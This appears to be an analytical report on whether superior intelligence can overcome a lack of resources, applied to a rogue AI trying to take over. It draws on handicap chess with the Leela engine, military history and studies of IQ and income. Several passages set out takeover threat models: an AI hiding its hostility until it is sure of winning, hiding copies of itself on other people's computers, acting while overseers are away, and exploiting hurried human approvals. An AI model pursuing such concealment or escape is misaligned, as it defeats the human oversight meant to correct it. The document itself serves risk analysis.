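titotal and Hintze both used Stockfish, which nobody had designed to play without a queen. An engine looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and replies, and Stockfish's search assumes that the opponent will always find the best reply. With equal pieces, that is sensible. But a side that is a queen down will lose to perfect play whatever it does, so the search has little reason to prefer a move that would give a human trouble.

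Suppose Stockfish can choose between two moves in a lost position. One loses slowly to any reasonable play. The other loses immediately if the opponent finds the one correct reply, but wins if the opponent misses it, as seven in ten club players would. The first move is better against a perfect opponent because it lasts longer, but the second is better against a club player.

The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, set out to make it play well against weaker opponents when it starts with fewer pieces. They first used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine choose its moves on the assumption that its opponent will play weaker ones. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), this worked less well as the handicap grew, and worst when bishops were missing, because the network seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still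 on the board. The volunteers then trained networks for handicap games. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, explains that the training games usually pit an ordinary Leela network against networks that imitate human play, and that each new network has needed between 100,000 and 500,000 training games.

Developers also had to change how the engine searches. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that an engine playing with a handicap improved as it examined more positions, but only up to a point, after which it got worse. Against a fixed opponent, an engine using ordinary search and starting without its queen won 35 percent of games when it examined 800 positions per move and 25 percent when it examined 20,000. Extra search began to hurt sooner with bigger handicaps, at around 20,000 positions with a knight missing and 800 with a queen missing.

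More search also made the simulated opponent stronger, until the engine was again choosing its moves against perfect replies. Joshi fixed this by letting the search study the opponent's options only briefly, then freezing its estimate of how likely each reply is. More search then improves the engine's own moves, while the simulated opponent still makes mistakes. With this change, the win rate at queen odds rose from 58 percent with a search of 800 positions to 82 percent with 20,000. Joshi reports that the change raised the Leela bots' rating against people online by about 150 Elo points.

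So 25 times as much search made the ordinary engine play worse, because it chose moves suited to a different opponent from the one it faced. Modelling the world includes modelling the opponent. Although titotal's Stockfish was superb at ordinary chess, it was rather poor at playing a weaker opponent when it started with fewer pieces.

The handicap bots also avoid even exchanges, for the same reason that titotal looked for them. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) explains that the ratio between the two sides matters, so it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. Keeping pieces on the board also keeps the position complicated, which gives a human more chances to make mistakes. A player on Lichess, the website where the bots play, recalled that after the first games against the queen-odds bot, "It seemed to us we were playing against God." He and his friends later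 won a few games by staying calm, keeping the position simple and exchanging pieces.

### What Leela has won without a rook or a queen

On 29 November 2025, strong players competed against Leela for prize money at a chess club in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games in which the engine started without a rook. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at the speed of a fast game and played up to a dozen opponents at once on a computer in Kaufman's home. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. This gave it a performance rating of about 2321, although many of the opponents were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings indicated.

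The site where they played scores each player's accuracy by comparing their moves with an engine's choices. Nobody beat Leela with a score below 97 percent, and some players lost with scores as high as 92 percent. Most of the defeats came from deep tactics that a master could usually see with enough time. Leela kept creating positions with such tactics until the human missed something.

The results are more surprising in fast games. Between February and December 2025, Leela gave rook odds to grandmasters in the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds per move, and scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players alive, lost matches to it at both knight and rook odds. Jaan Ehlvest, once the world number five, lost a match to it at queen odds in July 2025. Restrepo's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* quotes a message from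 Kaufman describing the match. Ehlvest was 63 and thought he had lost mainly because he moved too fast.

In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive fast games, with Leela playing without a queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the engine scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, after which Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Titled players then played more than 400 games at the slower speed, and grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize despite a losing record on his first day. A second challenge, in which Leela plays without either of its knights, began on 21 March.

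| Leela's handicap in fast games | Opponent | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Nakamura | level |
| Queen | Ehlvest | 3–1 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Xiong | 14–20 |

Kaufman runs the bots and wrote most of these reports, so he is not neutral, but the Jerusalem games are public and anyone can replay them. Results from casual online games deserve more suspicion. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post that compares results by rating and handicap, gives two reasons why they may make the engine look stronger than it is. Players who keep losing stay to try again after those who keep winning have got bored and left. Players also tend to copy Leela's speed and move too fast.

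This evidence badly weakens titotal's particular result. A player rated 1100 beat Stockfish nine times out of ten with an extra queen, but the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player must be about as strong as an international master, or about 2400, to break even with the queen-odds bot in fast games. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the games were played at different speeds, but the 1100 player would probably lose to the newer bot. Most of the change came from people working specifically on how engines play with fewer pieces, rather than from ordinary progress in engines, since Stockfish's developers credit version 18 with a gain of at most 46 points over version 17.

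His general claim is still true. There is always some handicap that no amount of skill can overcome. In chess, for example, a lone king can't checkmate. But anyone who had used Stockfish's games to estimate where that limit lay would have been far off, even though the rules of chess are completely known. There is less reason to trust a similar guess about how much an AI could do with a few rented servers.

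### Time to think

The handicap matters much more when people have time to think. The Leela Chess Zero project found that Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in the grandmasters' fast games and 2321 in the slow Jerusalem games, a gap of about 600 points. The usual estimate is that people play about 500 points better at the slower speed.

In a game of 60 moves, the Jerusalem players had about two hours each and the grandmasters about five minutes, so giving people 24 times as long helped them about as much as dividing Leela's strength by 32. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because the young players in Jerusalem were better than their ratings. Kaufman, then 78, noticed the same effect in his own games. With an extra queen, he generally lost to Leela in fast games and won in slower ones.

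This supports Grace's expectation that an independent AI would have its greatest advantage in brief, fast exchanges. People with a month to respond to something suspicious would be in a similar position to the Jerusalem players, and might do even better, while a bank clerk with forty seconds to approve a payment would be in a position closer to Ehlvest's.

### What the chessboard leaves out

Chess players can add to their forces only by promoting pawns, so handicap games test almost only who wins with given resources. They don't measure how fast a player could use skill to gain new resources, which is the main point in dispute about AI. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, a captured piece joins the side that took it, which is closer to what happens when a hacker takes over a server. Leaving out such gains favours the side that starts with more, while including them would help whichever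 side could grow faster.

Leela also can't invent a new piece, and titotal counts technological advances among the things that would help the more intelligent side in real life. He is probably right over decades, but in a conflict that lasts a week, the side that already has laboratories and factories might gain more from a new design than the side that thought of it.

Chess also leaves out defection and betrayal, which titotal says favour intelligence, since a clever player could persuade the other side's knights to desert. Yet the ban on outside help in these matches favours Leela a great deal. The organisers in Jerusalem took care to rule out cheating, which in chess mostly means asking an engine for moves. Someone with an extra rook and a copy of Stockfish would beat Leela nearly every time. People in conflict with a rogue AI would be free to use such help, and titotal suggests that a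 weaker AI that cooperated with them might defeat a much more intelligent one, though this depends on the weaker AI really being on their side.

The rule that players take turns also favours people. However fast Leela thinks, it has to wait for its opponent to move, whereas an AI in a computer network could take a thousand actions while the people responsible for the network were away.

The scoring favours the machine, because a draw gives Leela half a point, whereas an attempted takeover that ended in stalemate would presumably leave people in charge. The humans avoided defeat in 13 of the 31 games in Jerusalem, and the grandmasters in 20 of their 59. In the comments under Kaufman's report on Nakamura, the amateur Pablo Restrepo posted three games he had drawn at rook odds. In two of them he blocked the position and moved his king back and forth between two squares for dozens of moves. Leela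 often allows early draws because its settings are designed for an opponent good enough to score half the points. An AI that had to win would need to take more risks.

Both chess players can also see the whole board. Hidden information usually favours whoever is better at deception and at guessing what others are hiding, and titotal takes this to be the more intelligent side. Hidden information can also help people if they monitor an AI system without revealing their methods to it.

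Finally, a chess game starts at an agreed time, and both players know that the queen is missing. In a real conflict, either side might avoid such conditions. People could keep an AI system switched off, or disconnect it before it did anything. The AI might hide its hostility. A reader who commented on titotal's post argued that his case fails because it relies on the condition "if a rogue AI is caught early on". According to the commenter, a hostile AI would not reveal itself at its weakest, and nobody would learn of the conflict until the AI had made sure of winning.

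That is a good reply to anyone who expects the fight to begin while the AI is still a queen down. It doesn't refute titotal's claim, which was about an AI that people catch early, because they could catch an AI that hadn't chosen to start a fight. How long a real system could safely wait depends on its rivals and on the people watching it, and chess has no counterpart to either.

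## What wars and conquests show about numbers, wealth and skill

Researchers can't choose each side's advantages in a war, as they can in handicap chess, so they compare what each side started with across many past battles and wars.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle disputes the idea that the side with more people, output and soldiers usually wins wars. In *Military Power* (2006, first published in 2004), he writes that the standard measures of military capability are "no better than coin flips" at predicting real outcomes. Experts with much more detailed information also do badly. Before the 1991 Gulf War, academics, officers and government analysts gave the US Congress estimates of American casualties. The closest was more than twice the true figure, most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were more than 200 times too high.

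Biddle thinks these forecasts leave out "force employment", the doctrine and tactics by which armies use what they have. By 1914, firepower had made it suicidal for large groups of soldiers to cross open ground. By 1918, some armies had learned to survive by spreading out, using cover, moving in small independent units and firing at the enemy to keep his head down. Biddle calls this the modern system. An army that can't do these things loses its soldiers before their numbers make a difference, so on his account a larger army may have a decisive advantage or almost none.

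Biddle tested his theory on three battles, on three statistical databases and in a simulation. The simulation was based on 73 Easting, a desert battle of 1991 in which an American armoured cavalry regiment attacked an Iraqi division. Researchers had gone to the battlefield soon afterwards to reconstruct what each tank, truck and infantry team did minute by minute. Biddle reran the battle with seven variations in technology and tactics, and reports that the results supported his theory over those based on equipment alone. This is the closest that the study of war comes to a controlled experiment, but the results depend partly on the programmers' beliefs about how fighting works. The theory covers only conventional armies fighting over land, not guerrillas, sea battles or biological weapons.

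Choosing better tactics with the same tanks is intelligence in the narrow sense, so Biddle's results are evidence that intelligence matters a good deal even when resources are fixed. But an army must be able to use the right tactics as well as know them. Many armies have failed to adopt the modern system because it is complicated and requires painful political and social changes.

### Skill that wealth pays for

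Michael Beckley, another political scientist, thinks much of what looks like skill comes from wealth. In *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010), he used a set of 381 battles since 1900 that Biddle and Stephen Long had corrected for an earlier study. He measured how well the two sides fought by dividing the attacker's casualties by the defender's. The side with the higher income per head usually did better, soldier for soldier. He found the same pattern in separate data on wars between two countries from 1898 to 1987. In an extreme case, the Battle of Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army with Maxim guns and modern rifles killed 11,000 Sudanese fighters and lost 49 of its own soldiers.

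Biddle and Long found that education, culture, democracy and a country's record of coups all affected the casualty ratio. Beckley repeated their analysis on 223 battles and added income per head. Education and most of the cultural differences were then no longer statistically significant, and democracy was associated with worse results. If his equation uses natural logarithms, an attacker three times as rich per head as the defender would suffer about 38 percent fewer casualties for each one it inflicted than if the two were equally rich.

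The evidence that wealth is the main cause is weaker than the evidence that it helps. Adding income to the equation raised the share of the variation it explained from 42 to 46 percent, so more than half remained unexplained. When Beckley measured development by energy use or steel production instead of income, the effect was no longer statistically significant once he took culture into account. He says the results give mixed support to the claim that development matters most.

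Beckley also has a good explanation for the coin-flip results. Countries rarely fight when one of them is clearly stronger and equally determined, because the other usually gives in first. So in most wars that do break out, the weaker side's greater determination makes up for its fewer resources. Similarly, weight is a poor predictor of who wins professional boxing matches only because boxers fight in weight classes. Biddle recognises this problem too, and it is one reason he used a simulation.

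*The power of nations* (Beckley, 2018) measures a country's resources after subtracting what it spends on policing, protecting and serving its own people. It finds that this remainder predicts the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years better than the usual totals do. By this method, humanity's lead over an AI would be smaller than world output suggests, since people need most of that output to live on. An AI would also have running costs, mainly for compute and electricity.

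It is unclear which side of the debate Beckley's main result supports. He describes economic development as efficiency in production, which depends on machines and power stations but also on skilled engineers and managers. Development is therefore partly a physical resource and partly the result of earlier thinking. It is also slow to acquire. In the mid-1930s Fascist Italy spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States did, yet it entered the Second World War with biplanes that flew at half the speed of Allied aircraft. In Beckley's full analysis, military spending per soldier made no significant difference once he included income.

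Stealing designs doesn't solve the problem either. Germany needed three years to copy the British battleship *Dreadnought*, and the Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon four years after the United States did. Beckley argues that modern weapons are harder to copy because they depend on satellites, sensors and command centres. An AI that stole the plans for a fighter jet would still have no mechanics or spare parts.

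### Small countries that outlast large ones

Weak countries sometimes win wars, and they have won more often over time. Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005) counted 200 conflicts since 1800 in which one side was much stronger. The stronger side won 71.5 percent of them, but its share fell from 88.2 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 48.8 percent in the second half of the twentieth.

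These wars were less lopsided than they sound. Ivan Arreguín-Toft measures power by multiplying a country's population by the size of its armed forces, then halves the stronger side's result because it has commitments elsewhere. He counts a war as asymmetric if the stronger side still has at least five times as much power. A war would qualify if one country had 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as the other. An AI that began with a few rented servers would be much further behind its opponents than that.

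In an earlier article with the same title, Arreguín-Toft (2001) attributed the weak side's victories to strategy. A direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect approach tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight, through guerrilla warfare or attacks on civilians. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger side won 76 percent of the wars. When they used different approaches, the weaker side won 63 percent, and the wars lasted nearly five years on average, compared with under three for the others.

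| Period | Wars the weaker side won | Wars with opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 51.2% | 22.2% |

The two columns rise together, but strategy accounts for only a small part of the trend. If the weaker side had won 63 percent of wars with opposite approaches and 24 percent of the rest in every period, its overall share of wins would have risen from about 26 percent to about 33 percent. It actually rose from 12 percent to 51 percent. The percentages imply that only about 22 wars in the set had opposite approaches. Arreguín-Toft also notes that records of forces and strategies are missing for many civil and colonial wars. Other explanations for the trend include the spread of modern small arms and of nationalism, which made conquered people harder to rule.

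His main example is Vietnam, from which the United States eventually withdrew its troops. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and armed forces of 2.5 million, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and armed forces of 256,000. American units destroyed North Vietnamese units in most large battles, so North Vietnam put more effort into guerrilla warfare. When its regular troops did fight, they tried to get so close so quickly that the Americans couldn't use artillery or aircraft without hitting their own side.

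North Vietnam never had to occupy Washington, so its victory is limited evidence about takeover. Arreguín-Toft even counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. An AI that only wanted to keep running somewhere might be in the guerrillas' position, but one that wanted control of the world would have to defeat people who had nowhere else to go. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued that weak countries win because their survival is at stake and the strong country's is not. In a takeover, people would be fighting for their survival, provided they knew it was happening.

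Guerrillas also need somewhere to hide and a population that supports them. In the nineteenth century, the Murids of the Caucasus ambushed Russian columns from the beech forests of Chechnya and disappeared before the Russians could respond. The Russians cut down the forests, brought up heavy artillery and had won by 1859. People hunting an AI that had hidden copies of itself on other people's computers might similarly have to shut down a large part of the network, which would seriously harm them too.

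### Lanchester's laws in real battles

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each soldier multiplied by the square of the number of soldiers. The law has a mixed record in real battles. J. H. Engel tested it in 1954 on the battle for Iwo Jima, where the United States landed about 73,000 troops against some 21,500 Japanese defenders. His equations matched the daily American losses closely when he took each Japanese soldier to be about five times as effective as each American. The defenders, who fought from tunnels and bunkers, lost despite this advantage. The Americans had 3.4 times as many troops, so by the square law the defenders would have had to be more than 11 times as effective to win.

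The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Engel estimated both sides' effectiveness from the same battle he used to test the law. In 2004, Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes ran a harder test with daily figures from the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes. Neither the square law nor the linear law fitted well, and several quite different equations fitted about equally. The laws help explain why numbers can matter so much, but they are too unreliable for calculating how effective an AI would have to be.

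### When skill runs out of time

Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. According to Biddle, Allied leaders had expected trench warfare like that of the First World War, and most German planners had also expected a long struggle. Germany also turned its skill into resources, since the victory gave it the factories and workers of a large part of western Europe.

Superior fighting skill was not enough for the Axis to win the Second World War. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that the Allies produced about twice as much as the Axis in 1942 and about three times as much in 1944. His population figures for 1942, which the review site Danny Reviews quotes, give the Allies 1.9 times as many people as the Axis with China included, but only 1.2 times without it. Harrison argues that Germany and Japan did well while the war moved quickly and their opponents were unprepared. Once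 it became a war of attrition, he argues, the Allies could survive their mistakes and replace their losses, and fighting skill mattered less than output.

No one in 1940 could have predicted from the output figures alone how far Germany would get. Harrison also credits the Red Army with beating Germany with a smaller material advantage than the western Allies needed, though the reviewer at Danny Reviews finds this generalisation dubious. But better generalship probably could not have saved Germany once its early campaigns had failed to force the Soviet Union or Britain out of the war, and the United States had joined them.

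Economic growth during the Second World War helped the side that was already ahead. CEPR's *The Economics of the Second World War* reports that American output rose 72 percent between 1940 and 1945, after inflation. Production of some weapons grew faster. American factories built about 48,000 aircraft in 1942 and 96,000 in 1944. An attacker who relied on skill therefore had perhaps two or three years before the other side's production offset that advantage. An AI that revealed its hostility early would face the same problem, although it might get much more done in two years than the German army did.

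### Cortés and Pizarro

Spain's conquests in the Americas are the best historical cases for the other side. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used them in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, to argue that a small group with somewhat better technology and a good deal of cunning has sometimes conquered a large part of the world in a few years.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, a few cannons and fewer than 20 horses. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, was one of the largest cities in the world. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace, lost control of the city, fought his way out with heavy losses and came back the following year to besiege it. The city fell in August 1521. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he met the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Atahualpa's army of tens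 of thousands was camped nearby. Pizarro invited him to a meeting and seized him in an ambush. The army didn't attack, and Pizarro gave orders to the empire through his prisoner.

Most of the people who fought for the Spanish were local allies. Kokotajlo puts the force at the final siege at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies, so the Spanish made up roughly 1 percent of the attackers. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. They had their own reasons for wanting Tenochtitlan destroyed, and they may have thought they were using Cortés.

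Disease also helped the Spanish. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed Atahualpa's father and led to the civil war that Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived. After readers of the essay pressed him on this, Kokotajlo added that such conquests may be possible only in times of chaos and disruption.

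His reply about the allies is stronger. The Tlaxcalans and the Aztecs' other enemies had been there all along, but Cortés brought them together, although he had arrived two years earlier with no local knowledge and depended on interpreters, above all an enslaved woman named Malintzin. Recruiting allies is a skill that counts as intelligence in the sense used here. After the fighting, the Spanish ruled Mexico, rather than their far more numerous allies. Kokotajlo's third example, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, captured ports around the Indian Ocean, where Europeans had no advantage from disease.

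These cases are a problem for Patel's view that power comes mostly from authority and trust, because Cortés had no authority in Mexico and people had little reason to trust him. But from the first day he could offer the help of men with steel swords and horses, who were willing to fight beside anyone who joined them. The tank objection, by contrast, is about a mind that has nothing at all.

Cortés also had resources beyond his 500 men. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him. Cortés defeated it in a surprise attack and persuaded most of the survivors to join him, so many of the Spaniards at the siege had come to Mexico with Narváez. Ships also kept bringing men, horses and gunpowder. Cortés used cunning to gain resources, but he depended on a rich empire that kept sending them.

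Successful conquests show that a small force sometimes wins, but estimating how often requires also counting the expeditions that failed. Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with similar weapons and ambitions, and four of them survived.

### Drones against tanks in Ukraine

In Ukraine, a drone that costs a few hundred dollars can destroy a tank that costs well over a million. The most common type is the first-person-view drone, which an operator steers into its target using a camera on board. By early 2025 the open-source analysts at Oryx had collected photographs or videos of more than 3,500 Russian tanks lost since the invasion of February 2022. Mines, missiles and artillery accounted for many of these, but drones became steadily more important. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, writing for the Royal United Services Institute in February 2025, estimated that small drones accounted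 for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed.

The drones' success seems to owe more to mass production than to cleverness. In the same report, Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones never reached their targets, and that most of those that hit an armoured vehicle failed to destroy it. Those figures imply that destroying one vehicle takes more than five drones, and often more than ten. The method works because drones are cheap. At $500 each, even fifty cost only $25,000. In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million drones that year, compared with 1.5 million in 2024.

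The drones are physical resources, just as the tanks are. They require motors and batteries, many of which come from China, and trained operators. Ukraine was clever to build drones when it was short of artillery shells, and to change the design every few weeks as the Russians learned to jam it. That gave Ukraine a lead, but the Russians copied the idea and built huge numbers of drones too. In 2024 they began using large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical cable, which jamming can't affect.

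So Ukraine is mostly a case of one kind of material beating another, with intelligence determining how well each side spends its money. Relying on tanks for protection is still risky, because a country's existing weapons can lose much of their value within a couple of years if an opponent thinks of something cheaper that needs far less steel and fewer specialised factories. The opponent would still need some factories, and whether an AI could get weapons made without people's cooperation is a separate question.

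### Human armies

People commanded all of these armies, and the differences in intelligence between them were tiny compared with the difference between a person and a mouse, or between titotal and Stockfish at chess. There is no reason to think the Spanish were cleverer than the Aztecs. Studies of war therefore have the same weakness as a study of whether height helps people reach a high shelf in which everyone is within a centimetre of the same height. Such a study would show very little about height, and would find that having a chair mattered more. If studies of war find that wealth or numbers matter more than intelligence, that is partly because intelligence hardly varied.

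Because these differences are small, history can't rule out a much larger effect from a much larger gap. The small differences also make Cortés a weaker example for Kokotajlo's argument than he first appears, because his success came from steel, horses, experience of earlier conquests and luck rather than from a superior mind.

Technology adds to the difficulty because it is both a physical resource and a product of intelligence. The Maxim gun was a physical resource to the soldiers who fired it at the Battle of Omdurman. They had not invented it, and most could not have built one. If the two armies had exchanged weapons and training the night before, the result would probably have been reversed. But the gun itself came from the previous century's work in chemistry and metallurgy, and from Hiram Maxim's ingenuity.

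## Intelligence and success among people, societies and species

Studies of war compare armies whose average intelligence was probably almost the same. Individuals differ more in intelligence, and psychologists have measured these differences for a century. If intelligence easily led to power, the people with the highest test scores should hold a large share of the money and the top jobs.

Grace doubts that they do. She reports that someone with an IQ of 130, which about one person in 44 exceeds, can expect to earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Elected politicians score only slightly higher than the people they represent. She adds that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. This is weak evidence, since Mensa attracts only those who want to join such a society.

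She also notices that many people who get rich from their intelligence are writers, comedians and songwriters, who use it to impress an audience. Scientists and engineers, who use it to make choices about the world, less often become very rich. If intelligence were very useful for strategy, she would expect people who use it that way to earn at least as much as those who use it to impress. She allows that the pattern may only reflect which fields have a few people earning nearly all the money.

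### Swedish conscripts

For decades the Swedish military tested almost every man in the country at about age 18. A written test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists interviewed the conscripts and rated qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and initiative. The interview matters because charm and political cunning count as intelligence in this report, and a written test doesn't measure them.

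In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer linked the scores of 1.3 million men to tax and company records. About 26,000 of the men ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The table compares other men with the median chief executive of a large company (one with at least $1.3 billion in assets).

| Measure | Men who ranked above this chief executive |
|---|---|
| Written test | 17% |
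| Interview | 8% |
| Height | 26% |
| All three combined | 5% |
| Income | 0.1% |

One man in 1,000 earned more than this chief executive, but about one in six had done better on the written test. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits. Some had become doctors or academics, but a third had gone into management, so a lack of interest in business can't be the whole explanation. Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still 9.7 times as much after adjusting for the three traits.

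The mismatch is not very surprising, because people at the extreme of one measure are rarely at the extreme of another unless the two are very closely related. Suppose test scores and incomes both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A man whose income is exceeded by only one in 1,000 men would typically have a test score exceeded by about 18 percent of them, almost exactly the Swedish figure. Higher scorers would have a real advantage, but test scores would account for only about 9 percent of the variation in income.

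The same data bear on Patel's suspicion that extreme power has less to do with intelligence than with height. Adams and colleagues found that the best prediction of who became a chief executive gave 58 percent of the weight to the interview, 31 percent to the written test and 12 percent to height. An extra centimetre counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points. Intelligence therefore predicted success better than height did, at least in Swedish business, though Patel was thinking of people like Stalin.

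Elected politicians in Sweden also score above average on intelligence tests. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 200,000 people who ran for office there between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won, and includes test scores for the men born from 1951 to 1980. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament about 0.84, equivalent to IQs of roughly 110 and 113. Average scores rose at every step from failed candidate to councillor, mayor and member of parliament. Elected politicians also outscored their own siblings, by about 70 percent as much as they outscored the population, so family background can't explain most of the gap.

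On the military's nine-point scale, members of parliament averaged 6.4, lawyers and judges 6.8 and doctors 7.4. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman use these figures in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* to argue that societies don't pick their cleverest members as leaders, and that a very intelligent AI would be more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. But medical schools choose students largely by grades and tests, while no party requires its candidates to sit an exam. The doctors' higher scores may be better evidence of how people enter each job than of whether a cleverer mayor would be more powerful.

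Researchers disagree about how cognitive ability relates to pay among the highest earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that among 59,000 Swedish men, ability rose with wages only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that it levelled off at one standard deviation above average, and the top 1 percent scored slightly worse than the men just below them. According to Linköping University (2023), the prestige of jobs such as professor, judge and member of parliament was also unrelated to ability within that group. University of Amsterdam (2023) cautions that the findings cover only Swedish men and only cognitive skills.

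The levelling off may not occur elsewhere. In a preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) used similar military tests from Finland and found that ability rose faster near the top of the income scale. The result held in his strictest sample of 336,000 men, and he can't explain why Sweden is different. But the best-paid men were roughly equally able in the two countries, clearly cleverer than most people but less clever than a great many others. The Finnish men in the top 1 percent of earners scored on average at about the 80th percentile, and the Swedish level, one standard deviation above average, is about the 84th.

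### How much people differ

Those who think intelligence is decisive can reply that individual people, like armies, differ too little for such studies to settle anything. Grace responds that people differ a lot when measured by chess ability. She puts the best and worst human players about 2,000 Elo points apart, and an amateur 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random. The history of chess programs fits this, since computers played at amateur level in the 1950s but didn't reach the world champion's level until 1997.

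This answer is reasonable for chess but shaky for intelligence. A master differs from a beginner largely in having practised for thousands of hours, which the Swedish test did not measure. The figures for random play are also guesses from a question-and-answer website. Depending on which end of her range is used, the spread among humans is either five times the gap below it or smaller than that gap. Stockfish is also rated about 700 points above Carlsen, so the range of chess skill extends beyond the best human.

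If the correlation of 0.3 held linearly far beyond the human range, a mind with an IQ of 250, ten standard deviations above average, would have an expected income three standard deviations above average. About one person in 740 earns more than that. Such an income is high, but far from enough to control a country. However, there is no evidence that the relationship stays linear, and all the data come from individuals who lived among other people, used the same technology and sold their work to the same employers.

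### Alice and Bob

Grace thinks those shared surroundings matter more than anyone's individual intelligence. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power came mostly from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. He also has banks, instant messages and millions of people to trade with, whereas Alice had perhaps an occasional meeting of several tribes.

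The anthropologist Joseph Henrich set out the theory behind this comparison in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In cumulative culture, people copy what earlier generations knew, add small improvements and pass on the result, often without understanding why a technique works. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people made food from a fern called nardoo, which is harmful unless prepared properly. Burke and Wills ate plenty of nardoo without following the local method, and wasted away. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived. Greater intelligence might have helped Burke and Wills a little, but knowing how to prepare nardoo would have helped them much more.

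Unlike Alice, an AI system trained on a large part of the world's writing would start with the recipes. Grace thinks AI systems could probably extract most of what they need from the Internet, and do it better than people can. But some knowledge is hard to find there, such as the habits people pick up from one another and the engineering work in a factory that even its owner may not be able to write down.

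Her comparison also suggests a limit on what one clever machine could do alone. A person twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, but not technology that is twice as good. Even with von Neumann's help, the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years to build the atomic bomb. We should not expect a mind somewhat better than one person's to outdo the work of 100,000 people.

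Grace makes an exception for tasks that depend on the best individual. If no living mathematician can solve a problem, an AI only slightly better than the best of them may outperform all of humanity on it. Finding a software flaw that every expert has missed could be such a task, but building a shipyard is not.

### Trevithick's grave

Patel draws on the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. Jones attributes the difference to the spillover effects of intelligence, since people in smarter societies cooperate more, save more and can organise the production of things like semiconductors. Researchers dispute the national IQ data because many figures for poorer countries come from small or unrepresentative samples. Prosperity may itself raise scores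 through better schooling and nutrition.

Patel's historical example doesn't depend on the national figures. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave. Britain had many inventors like him, and Patel thinks they helped it build a global empire.

Trevithick would have counted as a failure in a study of incomes, because such studies measure only what a person manages to keep. They are therefore weak evidence that intelligence produces little. Terviö cites Finnish research by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which about 7 percent of the men with the highest spatial scores became inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median. That difference is much larger than the gap in pay. Intelligence seems to help people more in creating resources than in securing them for themselves. Grace thinks it plausible that AI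 systems will earn no wages, in which case one that invented a new engine would, like Trevithick, gain little from it.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The traditional argument for the importance of intelligence compares species. Chimpanzees have hands and are stronger than humans. But humans have brains about three times as large, and whether wild chimpanzees survive now depends mostly on what people decide to do with the forests. The argument is that if a modest improvement in brains gave one ape that much power over another, a machine as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above chimpanzees would have similar power over people.

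David Chapman, a former AI researcher, objects in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and the Industrial Revolution almost certainly didn't happen because people had suddenly become cleverer.

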